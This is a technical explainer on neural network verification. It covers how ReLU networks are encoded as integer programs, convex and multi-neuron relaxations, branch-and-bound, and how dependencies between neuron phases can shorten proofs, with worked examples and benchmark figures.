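# Using dependencies between ReLU neurons to tighten neural network verification

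## The verification problem and how it becomes an integer program

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates it. Testing cannot prove this when the set is infinite, as is the set of all images that differ from one photograph by a little noise. Much of the field deals with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) because a ReLU behaves simply, either passing its input on unchanged or outputting zero. A proof must account for every combination of these two states that the inputs can produce, and each additional neuron can double the number of combinations. However, the state of one neuron often determines the state of another, and a verifier can use these dependencies to shorten the proof.

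### Networks, input sets and specifications

A feed-forward ReLU network sends a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes its pre-activation z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and then outputs y = max(0, z). The neuron has two phases. It is active when z ≥ 0, where y = z, and inactive when z ≤ 0, where y = 0. The phases overlap at z = 0, where both give y = 0. The final layer usually has no ReLU.

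A verification problem consists of a network, an input set and a specification, which is a condition on the outputs. The input set is typically a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the specification is typically a linear inequality. The standard example is local robustness of an image classifier. Every pixel of a correctly classified image may vary by up to some small ε, and the classifier is robust at that image if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the resulting box. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) treats this as one query per rival class, so a ten-class classifier gives nine queries, all of which must hold.

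Subtracting one score from another takes one more linear layer, so each query becomes a network with a single output f and the question of whether f is positive over the whole box. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses this form because finding the minimum of f is enough to answer the query. If the minimum is positive, the property holds, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

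Their toy network, small enough to follow by hand, has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The property is that −y₁ − y₂ always exceeds −5, or equivalently that f = 5 − y₁ − y₂ is always positive. It holds because the minimum of f is 1, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 2, for instance. The task is to prove this without trying every input.

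Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain the difference in terms of the set of outputs the network can produce from the input box. An incomplete verifier checks a larger, simpler set that contains this one. If every point in the larger set meets the specification, so does the network. If some point does not, the network may never produce that point, so the verifier has to return "unknown". A complete verifier checks the exact set and, given enough time, always returns yes or no.

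A complete verifier may need a very long time to answer a query. Bunel and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Under a time limit, a complete verifier therefore also leaves queries open. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (about 5%) timed out, and the rate for the worst network was 14%.

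### Bounds and stable neurons

A complete verifier usually begins by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's z that hold for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and the verifier can replace it with the equation y = z. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive, and the verifier can replace it with y = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable. If l < 0 < u, it is called unstable, though it may in fact always be active or always be inactive, with bounds too loose to show it.

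Interval arithmetic is the way to get bounds with the least computation. It finds l by multiplying each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adding the products and the constant. Swapping the limits gives u. For z₁ = x₁ + x₂, l = −2 − 2 = −4 and u = 2 + 2 = 4. The second neuron gets the same bounds, so both neurons are unstable, with outputs between 0 and 4.

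Applying the method to the next layer gives f ≥ 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which is too weak to prove the property. The bounds on z₁ and z₂ are exact. Tjeng and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic is always optimal for the first layer, because the network's inputs vary independently. The bound on f is loose because the first layer's outputs depend on each other. The toy network could reach −3 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 4, which would require x₁ + x₂ to equal both 4 and −4.

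Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, the family of methods that compute bounds layer by layer without solving an optimisation problem. Tighter methods in this family propagate linear expressions forward or backward through the network instead of numbers. They need a linear approximation of the ReLU, which can be derived from the integer program.

### The big-M encoding

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must take whole-number values. Off-the-shelf solvers for such problems are mature. Everything in a verification query is already linear except the unstable neurons, and each of these needs just one extra variable, the phase variable δ, which is 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Four inequalities then tie y to z:

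- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 gives the inactive phase. The third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth reduces to z ≥ l, which holds anyway. Setting δ = 1 gives the active phase. The fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to z ≤ u, which also holds anyway. Conversely, any pair (z, y) that the real neuron can produce satisfies all four inequalities for one of the two values of δ, so the encoding is exact. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves both directions.

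The encoding is exact only if l and u are valid bounds. If u were too small, the program would exclude inputs that the network can receive, and a solver could "prove" a false property.

The name "big-M" comes from a general trick in integer programming, in which a large constant M switches an inequality off when a 0/1 variable takes one of its two values. Here −l and u serve as M. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), the big-M formulation remains the most widely used for ReLU networks. The complete program minimises f subject to the box limits, one equation per pre-activation and the four inequalities for each unstable neuron.

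### The triangle relaxation

The program is hard to solve because δ must be a whole number. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. But y then no longer has to equal max(0, z), and we can calculate exactly how far it can deviate.

The third inequality gives δ ≥ y/u. Write the fourth as y ≤ z − l + lδ. Since l is negative, lδ is largest when δ is smallest, so lδ can be at most ly/u, and therefore

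y ≤ z − l + ly/u.

Collecting the terms in y gives y(u − l)/u ≤ z − l, or

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Conversely, any point that satisfies this bound along with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z also satisfies the relaxed program, with δ = y/u. With z on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the permitted points fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the graph of the ReLU, and the third is the line that bounds y from above. The literature also calls this the Planet relaxation, after an early verifier. Gokavarapu shows that no convex region can be tighter given only l and u for the neuron, though constraints that cover several neurons jointly can be.

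For the toy network the bound reads y₁ ≤ (z₁ + 4)/2, and likewise for the second neuron. Substituting both into f gives

f ≥ 5 − (z₁ + 4)/2 − (z₂ + 4)/2 = 1 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1,

because z₁ and z₂ cancel once they stand in terms of the inputs. The property is proved, with no integer variable and no solver. This is also a small instance of linear bound propagation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure: start from the output, replace each layer in turn by linear bounds until only the inputs remain, and put in the box limits at the end. It runs well on graphics processors, and they put its advantage over handing the whole problem to an off-the-shelf solver at two to three orders of magnitude.

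The relaxation does not always work this well. With bounds of −4 and 4, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 2 at z = 0, where a real neuron outputs 0. Halving both bounds halves this excess and reduces the triangle's area, −lu/2, to a quarter. In a deep network, the slack in one layer loosens the bounds on the next, so the lower bound on f can be negative even if f never is.

### Branch-and-bound

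When the relaxation fails to settle a query, a complete verifier splits it using branch-and-bound on the phase variables. The verifier first computes a lower bound on f with all the δ's relaxed. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the verifier stops. Otherwise, it runs a candidate input through the real network to check whether it is a counterexample. If it is not, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates two subproblems, one with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1, and treats each in the same way. It discards any subproblem whose bound is positive or whose constraints contradict one another. If no subproblem remains, the property holds.

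The procedure must end because, once every phase is fixed, the network is a single linear function and a linear program gives the exact answer. But n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

Suppose a verifier used only interval arithmetic to bound the output f of the toy network. Its first lower bound on f is −3, so it splits on neuron 1. If neuron 1 is inactive, y₁ = 0 and f ≥ 1, which closes that branch. If neuron 1 is active, the bound is still −3, so the verifier splits again on neuron 2. If neuron 2 is inactive, f ≥ 1 and that branch closes too. If both neurons are active, solving a linear program shows that only inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 0 are possible, and f = 5 for those inputs. The verifier therefore has to close three branches to prove a property that the triangle bound proves without splitting.

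Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, trace the cost of the search to two quantities, the number of unstable neurons and the tightness of the relaxation. Measurements by Tjeng and colleagues on classifiers of handwritten digits bear this out. The total number of neurons turned out to be a poor guide:

| Total ReLU neurons | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
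|---|---|---|
| 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two rows are the same architecture after different training. The networks also differ in how many rival classes the bounds alone can rule out, which makes the comparison less clean. The bounds rule out between six and seven in the first and third rows, about three in the second and none in the last. Still, size does not easily explain why a network of 500 neurons takes far longer than one of 48,000.

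The first row also shows how much a good relaxation can reduce the search. With 121 unstable neurons there are about 2.7 × 10³⁶ combinations of phases, yet the solver explored fewer than two search nodes per image on average, and none for at least half of the images. Tjeng and colleagues then loosened the encoding by replacing both −l and u with the larger of the two. The average rose to about 1,279 nodes, and 3% of the images hit the time limit. Some of that increase probably comes from extra unstable neurons, since a looser relaxation in early layers gives wider bounds in later ones. This makes it hard to vary the relaxation and the number of unstable neurons separately.

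The leading tools still take a similar approach, although they have moved away from general MILP solvers. Ladner and colleagues report that the best-performing tools of 2026 combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound. α,β-CROWN still uses an integer-programming formulation for smaller networks.

### Splitting a phase or splitting the input

A verifier can also split the input box by halving the range of one input and treating each half as a new problem. Halving both ranges of the toy network gives four smaller boxes, and interval arithmetic verifies all of them. Where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 2, z₁ runs from 0 to 4 and z₂ from −4 to 0, so both neurons are stable and f ≥ 1. Where the inputs have opposite signs, both neurons stay unstable, but neither output can exceed 2, so again f ≥ 1.

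An input split makes it easy to tighten the bounds of every layer. A phase split is certain to fix one neuron, but Bunel and colleagues note that it may do little for the layers before that neuron. Recomputing all the bounds after each phase split also takes a lot of computation. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations mostly keep their initial hidden-layer bounds. Input splitting also works with any activation function, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out, whereas phase splitting gives a complete verifier only for piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU.

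Input splitting scales poorly with the number of inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for one that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image. Bunel and colleagues found little difference between a plain input splitter and a plain phase splitter on the five-input networks of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They split phases for image networks. Among the tools in the 2026 competition, PyRAT similarly splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

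The count of 2ⁿ combinations does not account for dependencies between the neurons' phases. In the toy network, z₂ = −z₁, so the second neuron must be inactive whenever the first is active, and a verifier that used this fact could have skipped the second phase split. Botoeva and colleagues, who built the verifier Venus around such implications, calculate that a single one rules out 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ combinations, a quarter of the search space.

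## What relaxing each neuron separately loses

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex description of a ReLU when only the lower and upper bounds on its pre-activation are known. But a verifier can also use the fact that the neurons in a layer share the same inputs, which makes their pre-activations vary together. Relaxing each neuron with its own triangle leaves out this dependency, so it allows combinations of outputs that no input can produce. As a result, some true claims can't be proved without branching.

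### A true claim that the triangles cannot prove

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.1
- z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − 1.1

The output is y = y₁ + y₂, and the claim to prove is that y is at most 1.

Adding the two pre-activations gives z₁ + z₂ = 2x₂ − 2.2, which is never more than −0.2, so the two neurons are never active together. Each z lies between −3.1 and 0.9, so an active neuron contributes at most 0.9. The network reaches this value at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the claim is true with a margin of 0.1.

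With l = −3.1 and u = 0.9, the triangle's upper side is y₁ ≤ 0.225(z₁ + 3.1), and likewise for the second neuron. Adding the two gives

y ≤ 0.225(z₁ + z₂ + 6.2) = 0.9 + 0.45x₂,

which is 1.35 at x₂ = 1. The relaxation attains this value at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, among other points. Both pre-activations are −0.1 there, so the real network outputs 0, but each triangle allows an output of 0.675, with both phase variables at 0.75. Since 1.35 is more than 1, the proof fails.

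The bounds on z₁ and z₂, −3.1 and 0.9, are already exact, so the error comes entirely from treating the neurons separately. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) describes the resulting region as the Cartesian product of the individual triangles and notes that its excess over the tightest convex region for the whole layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Relaxing neurons jointly

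One remedy is geometric. Instead of one region for (z₁, y₁) and another for (z₂, y₂), the verifier computes the convex hull of all the points (z₁, z₂, y₁, y₂) that the network can produce, meaning the smallest convex region that contains them. A linear function takes its maximum over a convex hull at one of the original points, so the joint hull gives exactly 0.9. A single inequality is enough:

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.225(z₁ + z₂ + 4.2)

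It has the same slope as the sum of the two triangle bounds but is 0.45 lower everywhere.

The hull is this tight only if the verifier uses constraints that relate z₁ and z₂. If it allowed every pair of values between −3.1 and 0.9, the joint hull would again be the product of the two triangles. PRIMA therefore first bounds the pre-activations and their sums and differences, using 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities for a group of k neurons. In the example, the eight inequalities, including z₁ + z₂ ≤ −0.2, describe the reachable pairs exactly.

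PRIMA then cuts this region along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. Both ReLUs are linear within each piece, so their outputs can be added exactly. Finally, PRIMA computes a convex region containing all the pieces. In the example, the piece where both neurons are active is empty, so only three pieces go into the hull. The geometric method therefore implicitly uses the fact that the two neurons cannot both be active.

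The time needed to compute an exact hull grows exponentially with the size of the group. PRIMA's predecessor, kPoly, computes exact hulls, so it has to keep its groups small. Tang, Zheng and Liu report in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* that kPoly divides a layer into sets of at most five neurons and forms groups of at most three within each set. PRIMA approximates the hull in polynomial time. It typically uses groups of three to five neurons and can process up to a hundred times as many groups. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks.

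Some groups are not worth computing because, as Tang and colleagues point out, their constraints follow from those of other groups. Their tool FaGMR estimates the volume of each candidate hull before computing it and skips groups whose hulls would be large and therefore loose. It took 11.2% less time than PRIMA on average and verified at least as many problems.

All these relaxations are incomplete on their own. The verifier MN-BaB combines them with branch-and-bound, using joint constraints to reduce the number of subproblems and a GPU-based optimiser to solve those that remain. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* introduced MN-BaB and reports certification gains of up to 28% on networks more accurate than those considered in earlier work.

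The more recent *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) jointly relaxes only two or three unstable neurons, all from a single layer, and relaxes the rest separately. Shmuel and Katz select these neurons with a score adapted from a branching heuristic, reasoning that such heuristics are already meant to identify neurons whose separate relaxation is too loose. The method then builds joint inequalities whose coefficients follow fixed sign patterns, four for a pair and 20 for a triple, and optimises the constant in each. To tighten a constant further, the method recomputes it under every combination of the chosen neurons' phases and keeps the loosest result, which is valid for all of them. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to improve the bounds on other neurons. All of these steps run once, before the search begins.

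Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an established complete verifier, and ran 344 robustness queries on six classifiers of handwritten digits, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query:

| Initial relaxation | Queries solved | Mean time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint for two or three chosen neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint for groups covering nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

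Being selective clearly helped here, but about two thirds of the gain over separate relaxation came from one network, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On many easy queries, computing the joint inequalities took more time than it saved. None of the six networks used only ReLUs, and the third row is the paper's own variant, so the experiment does not show how the method compares with PRIMA or kPoly.

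### Recording which phases exclude each other

The other remedy is to add a logical constraint on the phases. In the example, the network produces only three of the four combinations of phases: neither neuron is active at (0, 0), only the first is active at (1, 1), and only the second is active at (−1, 1). The two neurons are never active together, which the verifier can record as the implication "if neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive". Written as an inequality between the two phase variables, this implication also lowers the bound to 0.9.

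The two remedies work equally well on this example, but not if both constants are raised from −1.1 to −0.9. Both pre-activations are then 0.1 at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, so both neurons are active. The other three combinations of active and inactive still occur, so neither neuron's state implies anything about the other's.

| Constant in z₁ and z₂ | Both active | Separate triangles | Joint hull | True maximum |
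|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | never | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −0.9 | near (0, 1) | 1.65 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The original claim is false for the second network, but a bound such as y ≤ 1.2 is true. The joint hull proves this bound, but the separate triangles do not. An implication between the two neurons cannot help, even though both are active on only 0.25% of the input square.

For any constant between −2 and 0, the triangles overestimate the true maximum by exactly 50%. The neurons exclude each other only if the constant is below −1, so between −1 and 0 the error remains even though both neurons can be active at once. An implication between neurons must hold for every input in the set, so a single rare exception makes it unusable, but the same exception only slightly enlarges the joint hull.

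An implication directly links the phases of neurons, so fixing one phase can fix another and let branch-and-bound skip a split, as it would have in the toy network. A joint inequality between pre-activations and outputs tightens the relaxation but does not by itself identify which phase to fix.

Shmuel and Katz optimise an inequality separately for each combination of phases, and in doing so they can sometimes also detect that a combination is impossible. They suggest passing these findings to the branch-and-bound search but have not yet done so.

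### Ideal cuts for a single neuron

Using each neuron's individual inputs, not just their weighted sum z, can also tighten a relaxation one neuron at a time. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) call a formulation ideal if every corner of its relaxed region has whole-number phase variables. An ideal formulation gives the tightest possible convex relaxation of a neuron. The big-M encoding is ideal if z is the neuron's only input, but generally not when z is a weighted sum of several inputs from a box.

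The loss can be large. Suppose z is the sum of n inputs, each between −1 and 1, with n even. At the corner of the input box where the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, z is 0, so the true output is also 0. The triangle relaxation allows an output of n/2 there, but the tightest convex relaxation over the box allows only 0, because a corner is not a mixture of other points in the box.

Anderson and colleagues repair this with one inequality for each subset of the inputs. For the first neuron of the running example, the subset containing only x₁ gives

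y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 − 1.1δ₁.

This holds for both values of δ₁. If δ₁ = 0, the output is 0, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ is at least −1. If δ₁ = 1, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1.1, which is at most x₁ − 0.1 because x₂ is at most 1. Eliminating δ₁ with the big-M inequality y₁ ≤ 0.9δ₁ gives y₁ ≤ 0.45(x₁ + 1). The same steps give y₂ ≤ 0.45(1 − x₁) for the second neuron. Adding the two bounds gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.9, so the ideal cuts also prove the claim.

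The cuts succeed because the two limits slope in opposite directions along x₁, so x₁ cancels in the sum. They still do not relate the neurons to each other. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, they allow δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.9 with both outputs at 0, although the two neurons cannot both be active. This matters if the output is y₁ + y₂ − 0.45x₂ instead. Its true maximum is 0.45, which the joint hull gives. The triangles give 0.9, and adding every ideal cut does not lower that bound, which the relaxation attains at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that ideal formulations of individual neurons need not remain ideal when combined into a network.

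A neuron with n inputs can have 2ⁿ such inequalities, too many to list. A solver can instead add them as needed, since finding one that the current solution violates takes time proportional to n. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, did this in a linear program without phase variables. They tested it on the first 1,000 images of each test set, leaving out those that the network misclassified. For the digit classifiers without robust training, the numbers of images verified were:

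| Network | Triangles | Triangles and ideal cuts | kPoly | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| 9 × 100 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| 6 × 200 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| 9 × 200 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| Small convolutional | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |

The last column counts the images that a gradient-based attack failed to break, which is an upper limit on how many any verifier could prove robust. Ideal cuts did at least as well as kPoly's joint relaxation on four of the five networks, so much of the precision lost by the triangle relaxation can apparently be recovered without relating neurons to each other. But both methods left many images undecided. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them, since only kPoly exploits correlations between neurons.

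### The convex barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) named the limit of separate relaxation the "convex relaxation barrier". The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so a verifier that relaxes each activation separately cannot compute tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable neuron.

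Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every input box. Using different weights to compute the same function might make a network easier to bound, but for this function it cannot make the bounds exact on every box.

The obvious network for this function computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle bounds the ReLU by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output instead of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, observe that kPoly's relaxation also gives 1.5, because there is only one unstable neuron and so nothing to group. The inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ gives exactly 1. It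 involves only one ReLU, but it also uses x₂, which that ReLU's pre-activation does not determine. Mao and colleagues call such relaxations multi-neuron, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call theirs single-neuron, so the "single-neuron barrier" applies only to relaxations that use only the pre-activation z.

Given enough computation, joint relaxations can bound any network with one hidden layer exactly, which is why the joint hull was exact in the running example. Mao and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not extend to deeper networks, even if the verifier computes the best possible joint hull for every layer.

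Their example has two ReLU neurons in its first layer, with outputs u₁ and u₂. The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over the reachable pairs is 1. But any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. A relaxation that works layer by layer cannot exclude this point later, so its lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

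Relaxing several layers together does not remove the barrier either. For any fixed fraction less than one, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which relaxing that fraction of the layers together still leaves an arbitrarily large error. They insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, until no joint constraint covers both the part that produces the non-convex set and the part that depends on it. Only the convex hull of the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

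Mao and colleagues give two ways to restore exactness. One is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one that the relaxation can bound exactly, but their general construction uses the exact output bounds, which the verifier is meant to compute. The other is to split the problem. In their example, splitting on the phases of the two first-layer neurons is enough. If the first is inactive, the reachable pairs form a line segment. If it is active, splitting on the second gives a triangle and another segment. All three pieces are convex, and the best joint relaxation gives the exact minimum of 1 on each.

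Any complete verifier built on convex relaxation therefore has to branch on some networks, and a tighter relaxation can reduce how often it branches. Mao and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with the best layer-wise joint relaxation never needs more pieces than with separate relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Their count assumes that the verifier must compute exact bounds and that, with separate relaxation, it keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. In practice a verifier stops as soon as a bound settles the claim, so the difference may be smaller. The best joint relaxation also requires a great deal of computation on large networks.

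## Finding implications between neurons

A verifier has to find implications among many candidates before it can use them to skip splits. A network with 300 unstable neurons has 44,850 pairs of them, and each pair has four possible implications.

### The four types of implication

An implication over an input set is a statement of the form "if neuron i is in this phase, neuron j is in that phase" that holds for every input in the set. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, define it equivalently as a pair of phases that no input produces together. There are four types:

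| Implication | Contrapositive | Excluded combination |
|---|---|---|
| i active → j inactive | j active → i inactive | both active |
| i inactive → j active | j inactive → i active | both inactive |
| i active → j active | j inactive → i inactive | i active, j inactive |
| i inactive → j inactive | j active → i active | i inactive, j active |

The contrapositive swaps the two neurons and reverses both phases. It is equivalent to the original implication because both exclude the same combination of phases, but a verifier that splits on neuron j first must use the contrapositive.

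Whether an implication holds depends on the input set. The running example has pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.1 and z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − 1.1. For inputs between −1 and 1, the two neurons are never both active, so one being active implies that the other is inactive. If the inputs can reach 1.2, this implication fails, because both pre-activations are 0.1 at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1.2.

Each implication removes a quarter of all phase combinations, so ten implications about ten pairs with no neurons in common leave (3/4)¹⁰ of them, or about 5.6%. Two different implications about the same pair remove half, and either make each neuron's phase determine the other's or show that one of the neurons is stable. Search time may fall by a smaller fraction than the number of combinations, because branch-and-bound can discard many of the same combinations at once when a bound settles a branch.

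The strictest definition counts a neuron with z = 0 as both active and inactive. Under that definition, the two neurons in the first section's toy network, where z₂ = −z₁, are both active when x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the rule that they are never both active fails at those inputs. The verifier can still safely exclude the "both active" case, because both outputs are 0 there and it can label one of the neurons inactive.

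### Two neurons in the same layer

Botoeva and colleagues test a pair of neurons in the same layer by computing two ranges: the values of z₁ over the inputs where z₂ = 0, and the values of z₂ over the inputs where z₁ = 0. The signs then determine the implication:

| z₁ where z₂ = 0 | z₂ where z₁ = 0 | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 1 active → 2 inactive |
| positive | positive | 1 inactive → 2 active |
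| negative | positive | 1 active → 2 active |
| positive | negative | 1 inactive → 2 inactive |

If either range includes 0, the test finds nothing.

Two lines are enough to settle the question for the whole input set. Each input gives a point (z₁, z₂), and both neurons are active when that point is in the upper right quadrant. The quadrant's border consists of two half-lines, one with z₁ = 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 and the other with z₂ = 0 and z₁ ≥ 0. If both ranges are negative, no input lands on either half-line. The input box is connected and the network is continuous, so the reachable points form a connected set. Since this set doesn't meet the border, it lies entirely inside or entirely outside the quadrant. A single reachable point outside the quadrant therefore proves that no input makes both neurons active. The same argument works for the other three types with a different quadrant.

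Botoeva and colleagues rely on the neurons being unstable to guarantee a point outside the quadrant, since an unstable neuron should have a negative pre-activation for some input. This holds in the first layer because interval bounds are exact there. In later layers, loose bounds can make an always-active neuron look unstable. A verifier can guard against this by running any single input through the network. If the resulting point lies outside the quadrant, the proof is complete, and if it lies inside, the implication is false.

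In the running example, z₂ = 0 means x₁ = x₂ − 1.1. Substituting this into z₁ gives 2x₂ − 2.2, which is at most −0.2. Similarly, z₁ = 0 means x₁ = 1.1 − x₂, which makes z₂ equal to 2x₂ − 2.2, again at most −0.2. Both ranges are negative, and the input (0, 0) gives the point (−1.1, −1.1), which is outside the upper right quadrant. Therefore, if the first neuron is active, the second is inactive. If the constants are −0.9 instead, both upper bounds are 0.2 and the test correctly finds no implication.

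The result can depend on how the verifier does the algebra. Eliminating x₂ instead of x₁ gives z₁ = 2x₁, which has an upper bound of 2 when x₁ is between −1 and 1. This bound is too loose to establish the implication because it ignores that x₂ = x₁ + 1.1 cannot exceed 1. Where z₂ = 0, z₁ equals z₁ + λz₂ for any number λ. Interval arithmetic on this sum gives an upper bound of 0.9 for λ = 0, 2 for λ = −1 and −0.2 for λ = 1. All three bounds are valid, so the verifier can use the smallest.

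Loose bounds can make the method miss an implication in this way, but they cannot make it infer a false one. A computed upper bound is never below the true maximum, so if the bound is negative, the maximum is too.

Looseness can hide a great deal, as a related count shows. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, counted the neurons that different methods left unstable in 85 queries on classifiers of handwritten digits:

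| Bounding method | Unstable neurons, on average |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 |
| CROWN (linear bound propagation) | 302 |
| α-CROWN (CROWN with optimised relaxations) | 269 |
| Integer programs covering a few layers at a time | 102 |

At least 532 of the 634 neurons that interval arithmetic left unstable therefore never change phase. Since interval arithmetic misses so many neurons that are fixed unconditionally, it is likely to miss many implications as well. However, the tightest method needed far more computation. Zhao and colleagues ran it on 512 processor threads and allowed up to 30 seconds for each integer program.

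### Neurons in consecutive layers

The test is simpler for two neurons in consecutive layers. Suppose neuron i has an output between 0 and u and feeds into neuron j of the next layer with weight w. If neuron i is inactive, it contributes nothing to z, the pre-activation of neuron j. If w is positive, this lowers the interval upper bound on z by wu, and if the new bound is 0 or less, neuron j must be inactive. If w is negative, the interval lower bound rises by |w|u, and if the new bound is 0 or more, neuron j must be active.

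Botoeva and colleagues give an example of a neuron with input z = y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are ReLU outputs of at most 2 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds z between −1 and 2, so the neuron is unstable. If the neuron that outputs y₂ is inactive, the lower bound rises to 0 and the neuron with input z must be active. Positive weights can also produce implications. If z = y₁ + y₂ − 1.2 and both outputs are at most 1, the upper bound of z is 0.8, and it falls to −0.2 if either of the two earlier neurons is inactive. The neuron with input z can therefore be active only if both earlier neurons are.

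The subtraction is valid only if the bound on z comes from interval arithmetic over the outputs of the previous layer. Let y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 1, and let z = y₁ + y₂ − 0.5. The interval upper bound on z is 1.5. Subtracting y₁'s maximum contribution of 1 gives 0.5, so the test correctly finds no implication. The exact maximum of z is 0.5, because only one of the two outputs can be positive at a time. Subtracting 1 from that gives −0.5, and the test would wrongly find that z is negative whenever the first neuron is inactive. At x = −1, that neuron is inactive and z is 0.5. Botoeva and colleagues recommend tighter bounding methods because they reveal more implications. A verifier that uses them for this test has to recompute the sum without neuron i instead of subtracting from the tighter bound.

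They also state that an active neuron never forces the phase of a neuron in the next layer. This is true of the dependencies that interval arithmetic can detect, since an active neuron's output still ranges from 0 to u, but it is not true of networks in general. With the same y₁ and y₂, let the next neuron's input be z = y₂ − y₁ − 0.5. This neuron can be active, since z is positive at x = −1. But if the first neuron is active, x is at least 0, so y₂ = 0 and z is at most −0.5, which makes the next neuron inactive.

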